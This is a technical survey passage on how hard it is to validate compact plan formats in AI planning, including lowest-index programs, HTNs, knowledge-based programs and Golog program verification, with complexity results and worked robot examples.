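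Jonsson and colleagues also tried choosing actions at random. If every action can be undone, a random walk through the states eventually reaches any reachable goal. Their program picks a random applicable action at each step and gives up after a fixed number of steps. It can keep the chance of giving up when the goal is reachable below any chosen level. Each choice is fast and needs little memory, but the number of steps can be exponential. In experiments, neither their randomized planner nor the deterministic planner Graphplan was consistently faster.

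### The lowest-index program

A reactive plan can be very short and still hard to validate. Bäckström and colleagues give an example that works for any STRIPS task whose actions are numbered:

1. Set the current state to the start state.
2. If the goal holds, stop.
3. Find the applicable actions and execute the one with the lowest number.
4. Go back to step 2.

If no action is applicable in step 3, the program fails. It solves the binary counter for any number of bits, because only one action is applicable in each state before the goal. In other tasks, the numbering of the actions matters. Suppose a light is off, a door is closed but unlocked, and the goal is to open the door. Action 1 turns the light on if it is off, action 2 turns it off if it is on, and action 3 opens the door. The program switches the light on and off forever. If opening the door were action 1, the program would reach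 the goal after one action.

Validating this program is PSPACE-hard. Bylander's encoding of a Turing machine with limited memory produces a planning task in which at most one action is applicable in any reachable state. The program's run therefore follows the machine's computation, and the program is valid for the task exactly when the machine accepts its input. So validating the program is as hard as deciding whether a STRIPS task has a plan, even though the program is short and is the same for every task.

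A validator can look up the billionth action of a random-access plan directly. In a reactive plan, each action depends on the current state, so finding the billionth may require executing the 999,999,999 actions before it. If an algorithm could turn every fast, compact reactive plan into a random-access plan in polynomial time, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Bäckström and colleagues conjecture that compact formats based on the current state are hard to verify in general.

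Polynomial memory is still enough to validate the program. As with the finite-state controllers, the validator can simulate the run while storing only the current state and a step counter. It rejects the plan if no action is applicable or if the run lasts long enough that it must have repeated a state.

The same argument covers any deterministic program with limited memory in a finite deterministic domain. If the task has n variables and the program uses m bits of its own, including its current position in the code, the validator needs to simulate at most 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ elementary steps. If m is polynomial, validation is in PSPACE, even if the program needs exponential time to choose each action. This also holds if the plan must work from every start state in a set, because the validator can try the start states one at a time and reuse the memory.

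The bound assumes that the program tests only the current state. A test of what the agent knows depends on all the states the agent considers possible, and there can be exponentially many.

### Hierarchical task networks

A hierarchical task network (HTN) has one or more methods for breaking each large job into smaller ones. A method has a precondition on the current state and a list of smaller jobs and actions. A planner keeps replacing jobs with the contents of an applicable method until only actions remain. The planner usually has a choice of methods, so an HTN describes a planning problem and not a finished plan. But if at most one method for each job is applicable in any state, and each method fixes the order of its parts, the HTN has at most one expansion and can serve as a plan.

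Bäckström and colleagues show how to translate any automaton plan into such a network in polynomial time. Roughly, each state of the automaton becomes a job and each transition becomes a method. A network can do more than an automaton plan because its methods can test the state of the world. For example, a network can have a single job, "finish". For each action a, the job has a method that does a and then "finish" if a is applicable. Another method ends the job when the goal holds. In Bylander's tasks only one of these methods is applicable at a time, so the network does the same as the lowest-index program, and checking whether it succeeds is PSPACE-hard.

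The argument for polynomial memory works for this network because "finish" always comes last and leaves nothing to return to. If a job can call itself and still have work to do afterwards, the list of unfinished jobs can grow exponentially long, and a simple simulation needs exponential memory.

A reviewer might also check whether an action list fits a hierarchy, which means that some choice of methods produces exactly that list. This check can matter even for a plan that is executable and reaches the goal, because the hierarchy may also contain rules about how people want the work done. Without a fixed order among jobs, the check can be NP-hard even when actions have no preconditions, although executing the list remains easy. Suppose the hierarchy has one job for each of several sets, the parts of different jobs can be interleaved freely, and each job either performs one action for every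 element of its set or does nothing. A list with one action for each element then fits the hierarchy exactly when some of the sets together cover every element exactly once, and deciding that is a standard NP-complete problem.

Bäckström and colleagues leave open how a planner should find automaton plans. One suggestion is to solve a task with an HTN planner and keep the hierarchy it builds, which planners normally throw away when they output the list of actions.

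### Easy checking and short plans

The complexity of validating plans in a format limits how many tasks can have short plans in that format. The guess-and-check argument about formats with polynomial validation extends to any complexity class C. If a validator can check plans in a format in C, and every solvable task in some set has a short plan in that format, then deciding whether a task in that set is solvable is in NP with an oracle for C.

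For random-access plans, this gives the class Σ₃ᵖ, which contains questions of the form "is there a z such that for every x there is a y", where z is the text of the plan and x and y come from the validation problem.

| Format | Validation | Solvability, for tasks with short plans in this format |
|---|---|---|
| Action lists, macro plans | polynomial | in NP |
| Random-access plans, automaton plans | Π₂ᵖ-complete | in Σ₃ᵖ |
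| State-reading programs with polynomial memory | PSPACE-complete | in PSPACE |

Deciding whether a STRIPS task is solvable is PSPACE-complete. If every solvable task had a short automaton plan, PSPACE would therefore equal Σ₃ᵖ and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Short automaton plans may exist for more tasks than short macro plans do, but they are harder to validate and probably don't exist for every solvable task.

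The argument gives no limit for programs with polynomial memory. One such program, though slow, searches for a shortest plan at every step and works for every solvable task. Bäckström and Jonsson's argument against macro plans, that the first action reveals whether a formula can be satisfied, applies to every format whose first action can be read quickly. Unless P = NP, no planner can produce plans in such a format in polynomial time for all solvable tasks, however hard the plans are to validate.

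The limits hold only for formats that have to cover all tasks. The Towers of Hanoi has short macro plans, and writing its solution as a state-reading program would lose the guarantee of a fast check without making any other task solvable. A format is also not more useful just because it is harder to validate. The lowest-index program is PSPACE-hard to validate, but it fails to open an unlocked door if flipping the light switch has a lower number than opening the door.

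## Plans that branch on what the agent knows, 2012 to 2020

A reactive plan chooses each action by testing the current state, which an agent can't always observe. Suppose a robot looks after a machine with three components and has to test a component to find out whether it works. The robot can't follow the instruction "if component 2 is broken, repair it", but it can follow "if you know that component 2 is broken, repair it".

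An agent's belief state is the set of all states that are possible given its initial knowledge, actions and observations. After an action, the agent replaces each state in the set with the states the action could lead to. After an observation, it removes the states that the observation rules out. The agent knows a fact if it is true in every remaining state, and considers a fact possible if it is true in at least one. With n Boolean variables there are 2ⁿ states and 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 non-empty belief states, which is 15 for two variables and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for six.

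A knowledge-based program consists of actions, if-then-else branches and while-loops, and its conditions refer only to what the agent knows. Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi introduced such programs in 1995 to describe protocols for distributed systems. In *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans* (2012), Lang and Zanuttini worked out how hard it is to validate such programs as plans.

### A repair program

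Lang and Zanuttini (2013), in *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans*, a second paper with the same main title, give a program for the three components. The robot goes through them in order and does the following for each one:

1. If it doesn't know whether the component works, it tests the component.
2. If it knows that the component is broken, it repairs the component.

Suppose the robot knows at the start that component 1 works exactly when components 2 and 3 both work, and that components 2 and 3 don't both work. This leaves three possible states. In the table, 1 stands for a working component and 0 for a broken one.

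| Step | States still possible |
|---|---|
| start | 000, 001, 010 |
| repair component 1 | 100, 101, 110 |
| test component 2: it works | 110 |
| repair component 3 | 111 |

The robot skips the test of component 1, which is broken in all three initial states. If component 2 passes its test, component 3 must be broken, so the robot skips that test too. If component 2 fails, the robot repairs it and then has to test component 3. The same program works for any initial knowledge. Unfolding it gives an explicit policy that branches only on test results, but that policy is specific to one initial belief state.

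Zanuttini, Lang and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge-Based Programs as Succinct Policies for Partially Observable Domains*, rewrite the program as a loop: while the condition of some component is unknown, test the first such component and replace it if it is broken. They present this version as valid for any initial knowledge too, but as printed it fails in the example above. The robot already knows that component 1 is broken, so the loop never tests or replaces it. If component 2 passes its test, the robot also knows the condition of component 3, and the loop ends with components 1 and 3 still broken. Even a short, readable program needs validating, though Zanuttini and colleagues recommend knowledge-based programs partly because they are easy to read.

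### Short programs without quick equivalents

Knowledge-based programs can be exponentially shorter than any policy that an agent can execute quickly. The proof uses a family of tasks in which the agent has to deal with an unknown logical formula. The formula has n variables and consists of clauses such as "x or y or not z". For each variable there is also a switch, whose position the agent can't see. The agent can take four kinds of action:

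- ask whether a particular clause belongs to the formula;
- set a switch to true or to false;
- declare the formula satisfiable, which is an error unless the switches now satisfy it;
- declare the formula unsatisfiable, which is an error if the switches satisfied it at the start.

The agent must make a declaration without an error before a deadline. With ten variables there are 960 possible clauses. The deadline allows 971 actions, enough for 960 questions, ten switches and one declaration. The agent never learns the switches' initial positions, so it can safely declare the formula unsatisfiable only if no setting satisfies it.

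A short knowledge-based program solves the task:

1. Ask about every clause.
2. If the agent doesn't consider it possible that the switches satisfy the formula, declare it unsatisfiable and stop.
3. Otherwise take the switches in order. Set each one to true if the agent considers it possible that this switch is true and the formula satisfied, and to false if not.
4. Declare the formula satisfiable.

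Each test of what is possible amounts to a search for a satisfying assignment, but the program doesn't have to include the search procedure, so its length is polynomial in n.

Now suppose that for every n there were also a policy of polynomial size, and that its next action could be computed in polynomial time from its text, the task and the history so far. We could then decide whether a formula with ten variables is satisfiable by running the policy and answering its queries about the clauses until it declares a result, which takes at most 971 quick steps. A valid policy can't wrongly declare a formula unsatisfiable, because the switches might have started in a setting that satisfies the formula. The policy would then have received the same answers and made the same declaration, which would be an error.

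NP would then lie in P/poly, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time using a polynomial-size text that depends only on the length of the input. The polynomial hierarchy would then collapse, by Karp and Lipton's theorem. The argument depends on the deadline, because without it a short program with ordinary loops could try one setting after another and choose each action quickly, though it might need exponentially many actions.

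A table that lists an action for each belief state would be impractically large. The agent has to ask about every clause, and different formulas lead to different belief states, so the table for ten variables needs at least 2⁹⁶⁰ entries. This bound doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. However, Zanuttini and colleagues don't claim that knowledge-based programs are always the shortest format. For some tasks a finite automaton may be much shorter, unless the language also lets programs share subprograms and branch on the last observation.

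### Choosing the next action

These plans are shorter, but the agent has to reason before it acts. Zanuttini and colleagues prove that choosing the next action is Θ₂ᵖ-complete. Θ₂ᵖ is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with logarithmically many queries to an NP oracle, which in practice would be a satisfiability solver.

An agent doesn't know a fact if some run that fits its history ends in a state where the fact is false. Such a run is a short proof that the agent doesn't know the fact, so checking each condition of the form "the agent knows φ" takes one query. These queries don't depend on one another's answers, so binary search can reduce their number. With 1,000 conditions, ten queries of the form "do at least k of these fail?" are enough to find the exact number that fail. One more query determines whether that many conditions can fail in a way that makes the program choose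 a given action.

The problem is Θ₂ᵖ-hard even for a program with a single branch and an agent that hasn't acted yet. The proof uses a list of formulas, each implying the next. The program uses a combination of knowledge tests to choose one action if the first satisfiable formula is in an even position and another if it is in an odd position. Deciding which is the case is a known Θ₂ᵖ-complete problem.

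Zanuttini and colleagues give up only one of their five requirements for a policy format, that the agent can choose actions quickly. They admit that this is sometimes a serious problem but offer several reasons for accepting it. Modern satisfiability solvers are fast, and the agent needs few queries. The agent can also unfold the program into an explicit policy in advance, perhaps only for the next few steps. In tasks where the variables interact little, tracking beliefs and choosing an action both take polynomial time. Lang and Zanuttini (2015), in *Probabilistic Knowledge-Based Programs*, add that some agents have time to think, such as the Mars rover Curiosity, which covers about 150 metres an hour.

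These reasons are good for a slow robot with little storage or a poor connection to its base, but weaker for a long mission. Unfolding the whole program brings back the large policy that the format was meant to avoid. Even a few queries can be large, because a query about what the agent knows after t actions has to describe the world at each of those t steps. If the agent stores its belief state instead, it may have to store up to 2ⁿ states.

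### Validation without loops

A knowledge-based program is valid if, for every possible start state and every outcome of its actions, the agent can carry out the program and the program stops in a goal state within a bounded number of steps. Deciding whether a program without loops is valid is Π₂ᵖ-complete.

A run of a loop-free program is no longer than the program's text. To show that the program is invalid, one guesses a failing run and uses a satisfiability solver to check that the agent's knowledge would lead it along the branches in that run. Validation is therefore in Π₂ᵖ.

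Zanuttini and colleagues prove hardness using a program that tests variables x₁ to xₚ and then takes the action "finish" if the agent considers a formula φ possible. The goal is to have finished. The other variables in φ, y₁ to y_q, remain unknown. The program is valid exactly when for every choice of values for x there is a choice for y that makes φ true. In the earlier example, the formula "x differs from y" gives a valid program, while "x and y are both true" gives an invalid one.

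The random-access plan for these two formulas needs one action for each combination of values. The knowledge-based program needs at most p + 1, because a single knowledge test covers all values of y.

Part of the difficulty comes from the world model, since even a plain list of actions is coNP-hard to validate if the start state is unknown. A loop-free policy that branches only on observations is no harder to validate, because one bad run refutes it and a validator can check that run without working out what the agent knows. Lang and Zanuttini therefore place the validation of such policies in coNP, which is correct for goals about the state of the world. Knowledge tests raise the complexity from coNP to Π₂ᵖ. But the 2012 paper also allows goals about knowledge, and a plain list of tests is then Π₂ᵖ-hard to validate if the goal is that the agent still considers φ possible. When beliefs are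 easy to track, validating a loop-free knowledge-based program is also in coNP.

### A clock that counts belief states

With loops, a short knowledge-based program can run for a doubly exponential number of steps and then stop. Lang and Zanuttini built such a program by using the belief state as a counter. They write the belief state as a string of 2ⁿ bits, one for each state, where 1 means that the agent considers that state possible. The program goes through every string except the one with only zeros, changing one bit per round.

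To change a bit from 0 to 1, the agent takes an action that either puts the world into the corresponding state or does nothing, without showing which. To change a bit from 1 to 0, it takes an action that moves the world out of that state, if it is there, and into another state the agent considers possible. For two variables, with the bits in the order 00, 01, 10, 11, the count begins like this:

| Round | String | States the agent considers possible | Change |
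|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0001 | 11 | |
| 1 | 0011 | 10, 11 | add 10 |
| 2 | 0010 | 10 | remove 11 |
| 3 | 0110 | 01, 10 | add 01 |
| 4 | 0111 | 01, 10, 11 | add 11 |

After round 14 the string is 1000, the agent knows that both variables are false, and the program stops.

The strings follow the order of a Gray code. If a string has an even number of ones, the next string differs in the last bit; otherwise it differs in the bit to the left of the last 1. The program can apply this rule without writing out the string. It uses an extra variable to record whether the number of ones is odd, and it finds the last 1 with n knowledge tests that fix one variable after another. The program's text grows roughly with n².

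For n = 6, the program uses 25 variables, including auxiliary ones, and goes through 1.8 × 10¹⁹ belief states, which would take about 585,000 years at a million rounds per second. With the same variables, a program that is guaranteed to stop and branches only on the state or on observations can run for at most 2²⁵ steps (about 34 million) for each position in its text.

The agent makes no observations while running the program, so the program represents a single action list. Macro plans, automaton plans and random-access plans can be exponentially shorter than their lists, but this program is doubly exponentially shorter. Lang and Zanuttini used it in 2013 to prove that for some tasks every short plan needs knowledge tests, even if plans without them may contain loops and there is no deadline. They construct a task whose only valid plans do the same as the clock program. Changing the world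 at the wrong moment makes a variable false that has to stay true, and making a test at the wrong moment reveals a secret that the goal requires the agent not to know. Unlike the proof with the unknown formula, this proof needs no assumption about complexity classes.

### Validation with loops

Validating knowledge-based programs with loops is EXPSPACE-complete. The proof of hardness starts from a problem that Haslum and Jonsson had shown to be EXPSPACE-complete in 1999, which is to decide whether some action list reaches a goal from every possible start state when the agent can observe nothing. Given such a task, one writes a program that tries out lists:

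1. Let chance pick one of the task's actions, execute it and observe which one it was.
2. Advance the clock by one round.
3. Repeat until the agent knows that the task's goal holds or the clock runs out.
4. If the agent knows that the goal holds, make an error on purpose. Otherwise finish successfully.

The program is valid exactly when no list of actions solves the original task, because chance could pick any list that does. The clock ensures that the program always stops. Without it, the program would be invalid whether or not the task had a solution. The clock must also allow enough rounds to complete a solution if one exists. A doubly exponential number is enough, because a solution never needs to produce the same belief state twice. An ordinary counter of that length would need exponentially many variables, which would make the program too long for the proof.

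Exponential memory is also enough for validation. A validator can guess a failing run step by step while storing the current belief state and a step counter, each of which takes roughly 2ⁿ bits for n variables. A belief state stored with one bit per state takes 137 gigabytes for 40 variables and 141 terabytes for 50.

Removing loops therefore lowers the complexity of validation from EXPSPACE, whose hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithms, to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. It doesn't make any task unsolvable, because one can unroll every loop in a valid program. But Lang and Zanuttini prove that some programs with loops have no loop-free equivalent of polynomial size, since validation would otherwise drop from EXPSPACE to Σ₃ᵖ.

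Deciding whether a valid program exists within a given size limit is EXPSPACE-complete for programs with loops, as is validating such a program. For programs without loops, deciding existence is Σ₃ᵖ-complete.

### Uncertainty and format

For goals about the state of the world, the next table separates the effect of the world model from the effect of the plan format. Lang, Zanuttini and their colleagues don't give the PSPACE entries, which follow from the earlier arguments about programs with polynomial memory.

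| Plan | Known start state, predictable actions | Unknown start state or unpredictable actions |
|---|---|---|
| Action list | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Branches on observations, no loops | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Branches on knowledge, no loops | polynomial | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Branches on observations, with loops | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Branches on knowledge, with loops | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |

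In a predictable world with a known start state, the belief state always contains exactly one state, so testing the agent's knowledge is the same as testing the state and doesn't make validation harder. Uncertainty without knowledge tests makes loop-free plans harder to validate but leaves plans with loops in PSPACE, because a validator can still follow one run at a time. Adding knowledge tests in an uncertain world raises the complexity by one more level of the hierarchy for loop-free plans, and from PSPACE to EXPSPACE, an exponential increase in memory, for plans with loops.

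All these results are for a single agent. Saffidine, Schwarzentruber and Zanuttini (2018), in *Knowledge-Based Policies for Qualitative Decentralized POMDPs*, study several agents that each run their own program and can test what the others know. They prove that validation is then PSPACE-complete up to a fixed number of steps and undecidable without a limit. Some programs can still be checked automatically. Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues (2022), in *Program Semantics and a Verification Technique for Knowledge-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, translate questions about programs with knowledge tests into first-order logic and use automatic solvers to answer them for several well-known examples.

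## Golog programs, 1997 to 2026

Except for partially ordered plans, the formats described so far determine the agent's next action once it has checked the state or its own knowledge. Golog, a programming language for agents, also lets the programmer leave choices open. Levesque, Reiter and colleagues proposed it in *Golog* (1997) for controlling robots, industrial processes and software agents, and built a prototype in the logic programming language Prolog. The name stands for "Algol in logic", after an early programming language, according to Lespérance in *Golog & ConGolog* (2024).

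De Giacomo, Lespérance and Levesque (2000) explain the motive. Planning from scratch may take too much computation in all but simple settings, but a programmer often knows roughly how to do a job. The programmer can write down that outline and leave the details to an interpreter. Golog programs consist of:

- actions, such as pickupCoffee;
- tests, written φ?, which let the program continue only if φ is true;
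- sequences, δ₁; δ₂;
- choices between two programs, δ₁ | δ₂;
- choices of an object, πx.δ, which pick some object x and run δ with it;
- iterations, δ*, which run δ any number of times, including none;
- procedures, which are named programs that other programs can call.

"If φ then δ₁ else δ₂" abbreviates (φ?; δ₁) | (¬φ?; δ₂), and "while φ do δ" abbreviates (φ?; δ)*; ¬φ?. ConGolog, which De Giacomo and colleagues introduced in 2000, extends Golog with concurrent programs, whose actions can interleave in any order.

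Claßen and Lakemeyer (2008), in *A Logic for Non-Terminating Golog Programs*, use a robot that serves coffee in an office:

1. If the queue of requests is empty, wait.
2. Otherwise pick a person p, select p's request, fetch coffee and bring it to p.
3. Go back to step 1.

The programmer leaves the choice of person open in step 2, but the preconditions of the action that selects a request allow only the first person in the queue.

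The situation calculus describes the actions in a Golog program. A situation is the sequence of actions carried out so far. Every fact that can change has a successor state axiom, which gives the exact conditions for that fact to hold after an action. For example, the robot holds coffee after action a exactly when either a is pickupCoffee, or the robot already held coffee and a does not bring coffee to anyone. Unlike a STRIPS task, such a model can have infinitely many objects and leave facts about the initial situation unspecified.

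### Some executions or all of them

In Golog's basic definition, Do(δ, s, s′) means that program δ has an execution that leads from situation s to situation s′. Two papers from 2025, *An Automatic Sound and Complete Abstraction Method for Generalized Planning* and *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, still use it. The definition suits an interpreter that makes the program's choices itself. De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues describe one in *IndiGolog* that uses preconditions and effects to find an execution that is legal and terminates.

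If one successful execution is enough, validating a program can be as hard as planning. For a STRIPS task with actions a₁ to aₘ, take the program

(a₁ | a₂ | ... | aₘ)*; goal?

The program has a successful execution exactly when the task has a plan, so checking for a successful execution is PSPACE-complete too. It contains no information about how to reach the goal, so the validator has to find the plan.

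If something other than the interpreter makes the choices, every execution has to succeed, so the result can depend on whether stuck runs count as executions. Suppose a program sends a robot upstairs by lift or by stairs and then tests whether it has arrived, but the lift is broken. Under Golog's definition, the run that uses the lift is not an execution, because its test never succeeds. "Every execution ends upstairs" is therefore true, even though a robot that chose the lift is stuck. To account for such runs, Zarrieß and Claßen (2014), in *Verifying CTL∗ Properties of GOLOG Programs over Local-Effect Actions*, add an action "fail", which a stuck program repeats forever. A reviewer can then require that "fail" never occurs.

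In many applications, the agent makes some of the choices and the environment makes the others. Hofmann and Claßen (2024) treat this as a game in *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments*. They compute a policy for the agent's choices that completes the program and satisfies a given temporal rule, whatever the environment does.

The coffee program never ends, so it has no final state to compare with a goal. Reviewers instead check temporal properties of its runs. Claßen and Lakemeyer give two examples, "the robot eventually selects every request" and "it is possible that the robot never selects a request". Both hold for their program. The second holds because it is possible that nobody ever requests coffee. The first depends on the queue having a fixed limit. Requests can arrive between any two of the robot's actions, so with an unlimited queue they could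 keep arriving forever without the robot acting again.

Linear temporal logic describes single runs. CTL adds the quantifiers "on some run" and "on every run" but allows them only in fixed combinations with the temporal operators, while CTL* allows free combinations. The μ-calculus can express everything all three logics can.

### Three sources of undecidability

In *Exploring the Boundaries of Decidable Verification of Non-Terminating Golog Programs*, Claßen, Liebenberg and colleagues (2014) show that verification is decidable when the logic used for tests and descriptions, the effects of actions, and the program constructs are all restricted. Lifting any one of these restrictions makes verification undecidable.

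First-order logic alone is enough to make validation undecidable. If nothing is known about the initial state, the one-line program "φ?", which tests whether φ holds, succeeds from every possible initial state exactly when φ is logically valid. No algorithm can decide validity for all first-order formulas.

Letting a program choose objects also causes undecidability, even if the logic is simple and each action changes only the objects it names. Claßen and colleagues represent the infinitely many cells of a Turing machine's tape as objects. In each round, the program picks the current cell and a neighbouring one and performs an action that names both. The program reaches a certain state exactly when the machine halts.

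Verification is still undecidable when the logic is decidable and programs may use only ground actions, which name specific objects instead of picking them, so that each program contains finitely many different actions. Zarrieß and Claßen (2016) prove this in *Decidable Verification of Golog Programs over Non-Local Effect Actions*. They simulate a program with two counters, which makes the halting problem a special case of verification. The model describes an endless chain of objects that starts at an object called 0. For each counter, a marker is on exactly one object in the chain, and its distance from 0 is the counter's value. The action "increase counter 1" names no object. It moves the counter's marker from whichever object has it to the next one.

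An algorithm can decide whether a given sentence holds after a fixed list of such actions, but the same question is undecidable for programs with loops, even when the actions and logic are the same.

### Working backwards through a program

Claßen and Lakemeyer's method works directly on the program and the first-order model. It has three parts.

The first is a graph of the program. Each node represents the part of the program that remains to be executed, and each arrow represents an action and the condition for taking it. The graph for the coffee program, combined with incoming requests, needs only three nodes: one before the robot selects a request, one before it fetches the coffee, and one before it delivers the coffee.

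The second part, regression, turns a question about the situation after an action into one about the situation before it. The validator replaces each fact with the condition in its successor state axiom. For example, "the robot holds coffee after pickupCoffee" becomes "true", and "the robot holds coffee after waiting" becomes "the robot holds coffee".

In the third part, the validator attaches a formula to each node and repeatedly regresses these formulas along the arrows until they stop changing, which means they have reached a fixpoint. Claßen and Lakemeyer illustrate this with a program that sends any number of coffee requests to a queue with two places, where the question is whether the queue can be full afterwards.

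| Round | Situations from which the program can fill the queue |
|---|---|
| start | two requests |
| 1 | one or two requests |
| 2 | none, one or two requests |
| 3 | no change |

The answer is yes for every starting situation. To check "it is possible that the robot never selects a request", the validator works in the other direction. It starts with all situations in which the robot has not just selected a request and removes those from which the program cannot continue without selecting one. The formulas are stable after five rounds, and the resulting condition is that the queue is empty at the start.

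The formulas describe only the number of requests, not who made them. With 100 people, a queue with two places can have 10,101 different contents, but three formulas cover them all. This reduction is the reason to use first-order logic instead of listing the states.

If the method stops, its answer is correct, but it may run forever. Claßen and colleagues distinguish two reasons. First, to detect that the formulas have stopped changing, the validator has to decide whether two first-order formulas are equivalent, which no algorithm can always do. Second, the formulas may never stop changing. Suppose the queue has no limit, a program removes any number of requests from it, and the validator checks whether the queue can become empty. The first round shows that it can if it starts with no requests, the second if it starts with at most one, the third with at most two, and so on. Each round adds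 one more case, so the formulas keep changing, although the answer is yes for every finite queue.

### Restrictions that make verification decidable

Claßen and colleagues solve the first problem by allowing only two variables in each formula. A formula can reuse its variables, so it can still describe a path of three steps: "there are x and y with a step from x to y, and an x with a step from y to that x, and a y with a step from that x to y". But two variables are not enough to express that a relation is transitive.

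They solve the second problem by restricting effects in one of two ways. Context-free effects don't depend on facts that can change. For example, dropping an object breaks it if it is fragile, and an object's fragility never changes. Local effects may depend on the current state but change only facts about objects that the action names, as when an agent locks a particular door. An exploding bomb, which destroys everything near it, has neither kind of effect. STRIPS actions belong to both classes. The program must also use ground actions, though it can still choose an object from a finite list. Only finitely many formulas can then arise, so the method always stops.

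In one example, a robot collects dirty dishes from offices, and the question is whether some dish can stay dirty forever. The method stops after one round and finds that this is possible exactly when some dish is dirty at the start. The answer is correct, but the formula covers only a dish that is dirty throughout the run, not one that becomes dirty later and stays dirty. The rule needs to be worded as carefully as the program, because to include that second case the reviewer has to ask whether a dish can "eventually always" be dirty.

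In 2014, Zarrieß and Claßen proved that verifying any CTL* property is decidable when actions have local effects. Their logic has two variables and can count, as in "at most three objects are on the table". They build a finite graph of states instead of using repeated regression, then give the graph to an ordinary model checker, a program that tests temporal formulas on finite graphs.

In Zarrieß and Claßen's example, an agent removes object b from a table. Whether anything is left on the table depends on whether other objects were there, which the model doesn't specify. The graph has to record such differences, so Zarrieß and Claßen divide the possible start situations into types. A type records whether each relevant formula would hold after each combination of changes the actions could cause. Each changeable fact may be untouched, made true or made false, so k facts give 3ᵏ combinations.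 With 20 facts, each type needs about 3.5 billion entries for every relevant formula.

To decide whether a type is possible, the validator checks whether this description is consistent. For the two-variable logic with counting, this check is in NEXPTIME, the class of problems in which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in time exponential in the length of the input, here the description. Because the description is exponentially long, the whole problem is in 2-NEXPTIME, where checking a proof may take doubly exponential time. This is an upper bound, and Zarrieß and Claßen left the exact complexity open.

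### Actions that change unlimited numbers of objects

The restriction to local effects excludes some ordinary actions. For example, moving a briefcase also moves everything in it, including objects that the program never mentions. In their 2016 paper, Zarrieß and Claßen allow such effects but restrict how facts depend on one another. They draw a graph with an arrow from fact F to fact G if G helps determine the objects for which some action changes F. Verification is decidable if this graph has no cycles.

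The example is a data centre. Moving a virtual machine to another server makes all processes on that machine available, so "available" depends on "runs on". Repairing a server makes the processes it hosts available, so "available" also depends on "hosts", which depends on "runs on". The dependency graph has no cycles. The move works only if the new server is not overloaded, but this condition adds no arrow to the graph because it determines whether the action has an effect, not which objects it affects.

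In the simulation of two counters, each marker's new position depends on its old one, so each marker has an arrow to itself. This is a cycle, so the result doesn't apply. Without cycles, a validator can start with the facts that depend on nothing else and work upwards, and only finitely many effects are possible at each level. But the construction considers every subset of the effects at the level below, so each level can add at least one exponential to its size. Zarrieß and Claßen also define flat theories, which may contain cycles but must describe the affected objects without "there is" or "for all". These are decidable too. A program can check either condition from the text of the model.

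### Programs that test knowledge

A description logic is a logic of categories and relations, used in ontologies, that is less expressive than first-order logic. Zarrieß and Claßen (2015), in *Verification of Knowledge-Based Programs over Description Logic Actions*, use one for programs that test what the agent knows. In their example, a robot checks a gear for each fault it knows of and repairs those it finds. It then turns the gear on and checks whether it runs. If not, the gear must have a critical fault unknown to the robot, and the robot raises an alarm. The reviewer can ask whether the robot always comes to know that such a fault exists.

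If the agent can pick any object, verification is undecidable even when actions name at most one object, have no conditional effects and provide no observations. Zarrieß and Claßen therefore require the agent to pick only objects that it knows to have some property that not every object has. This limits the choice to objects named in the program or in the initial knowledge. The robot can discover that the gear has an unknown fault, but it can't pick that fault and repair it. Verification is then in 2-EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a doubly exponential amount of memory. Lang and Zanuttini's exact result for programs with a fixed set of true-or-false variables is one exponential lower.

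Checking even a plain list of actions takes exponential time in the worst case in this setting, because deciding whether a statement holds after the actions is EXPTIME-complete. The problem is PSPACE-complete if the model has no general rules about categories, such as "every fault is critical or uncritical".

### Unlimited objects, but few facts at a time

De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2016), in *Verifying ConGolog Programs on Bounded Situation Calculus Theories*, allow full first-order logic and let the program pick any of infinitely many objects. But in every situation the agent can reach, each changeable fact must hold for at most b objects or combinations of objects, where b is a fixed number. A depot with room for 50 parcels meets this condition even if an unlimited number of parcels pass through it over time.

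A validator can then ignore the identity of most objects. If the only changeable fact is which parcels are in the depot and the model names no particular parcel, there are 51 cases, one for each number of parcels from 0 to 50. De Giacomo and colleagues also keep the picked objects separate from the program text, so only finitely many texts can remain to be executed. The number of texts grows linearly with the length of the program, or exponentially if the program uses concurrency. Together these steps give a finite graph, and all properties in the μ-calculus become decidable.

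The published procedure for building the graph needs one correction. It merges two states if the same program text remains and the same pattern of facts holds, without comparing the picked objects. Suppose only parcel A is in the depot, and the program picks a parcel, announces it and then puts it in the depot unless it is already there. After the announcement, the facts are the same whether the program has picked A or a parcel outside the depot. But the next step leaves one parcel in the depot in the first case and two in the second. The comparison has to include the picked objects, which still leaves finitely many cases.

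The simulation of two counters breaks the bound because its chain has infinitely many links. But the bound also rules out models that the other classes allow, such as one with infinitely many objects on a table. Claßen and colleagues object that no algorithm can decide in general whether a model is bounded, whereas their own restrictions are easy to check. A designer can often guarantee a bound by building it into the preconditions, as with the limit on the coffee queue.

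| Result | Logic | Effects of actions | Objects the program can pick | Properties | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claßen and colleagues, 2014 | two variables | context-free or local | from a finite list | part of CTL | none given |
| Zarrieß and Claßen, 2014 | two variables with counting | local | from a finite list | CTL* | in 2-NEXPTIME |
| Zarrieß and Claßen, 2015 | description logic with knowledge | only on named objects | those known to have a suitable property | linear temporal logic | in 2-EXPSPACE |
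| Zarrieß and Claßen, 2016 | two variables with counting | unlimited, without cycles or flat | from a finite list | CTL* | none given |
| De Giacomo and colleagues, 2016 | full first-order | any that keep the facts bounded | any | μ-calculus | none given |

None of these results covers procedures that call themselves, because the stack of unfinished calls can grow without limit.

### Implementations and recent work

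Claßen (2018) acknowledges in *Symbolic Verification of GOLOG Programs with First-Order BDDs* that most of this research is theoretical. He implemented the fixpoint method using a first-order version of binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that represent logical formulas compactly. The diagrams help because formulas grow with each regression and the validator has to recognise when two are equivalent. *Vergo*, a Golog system for testing verification algorithms, contains a theorem prover for full first-order logic, whereas earlier systems relied on Prolog.

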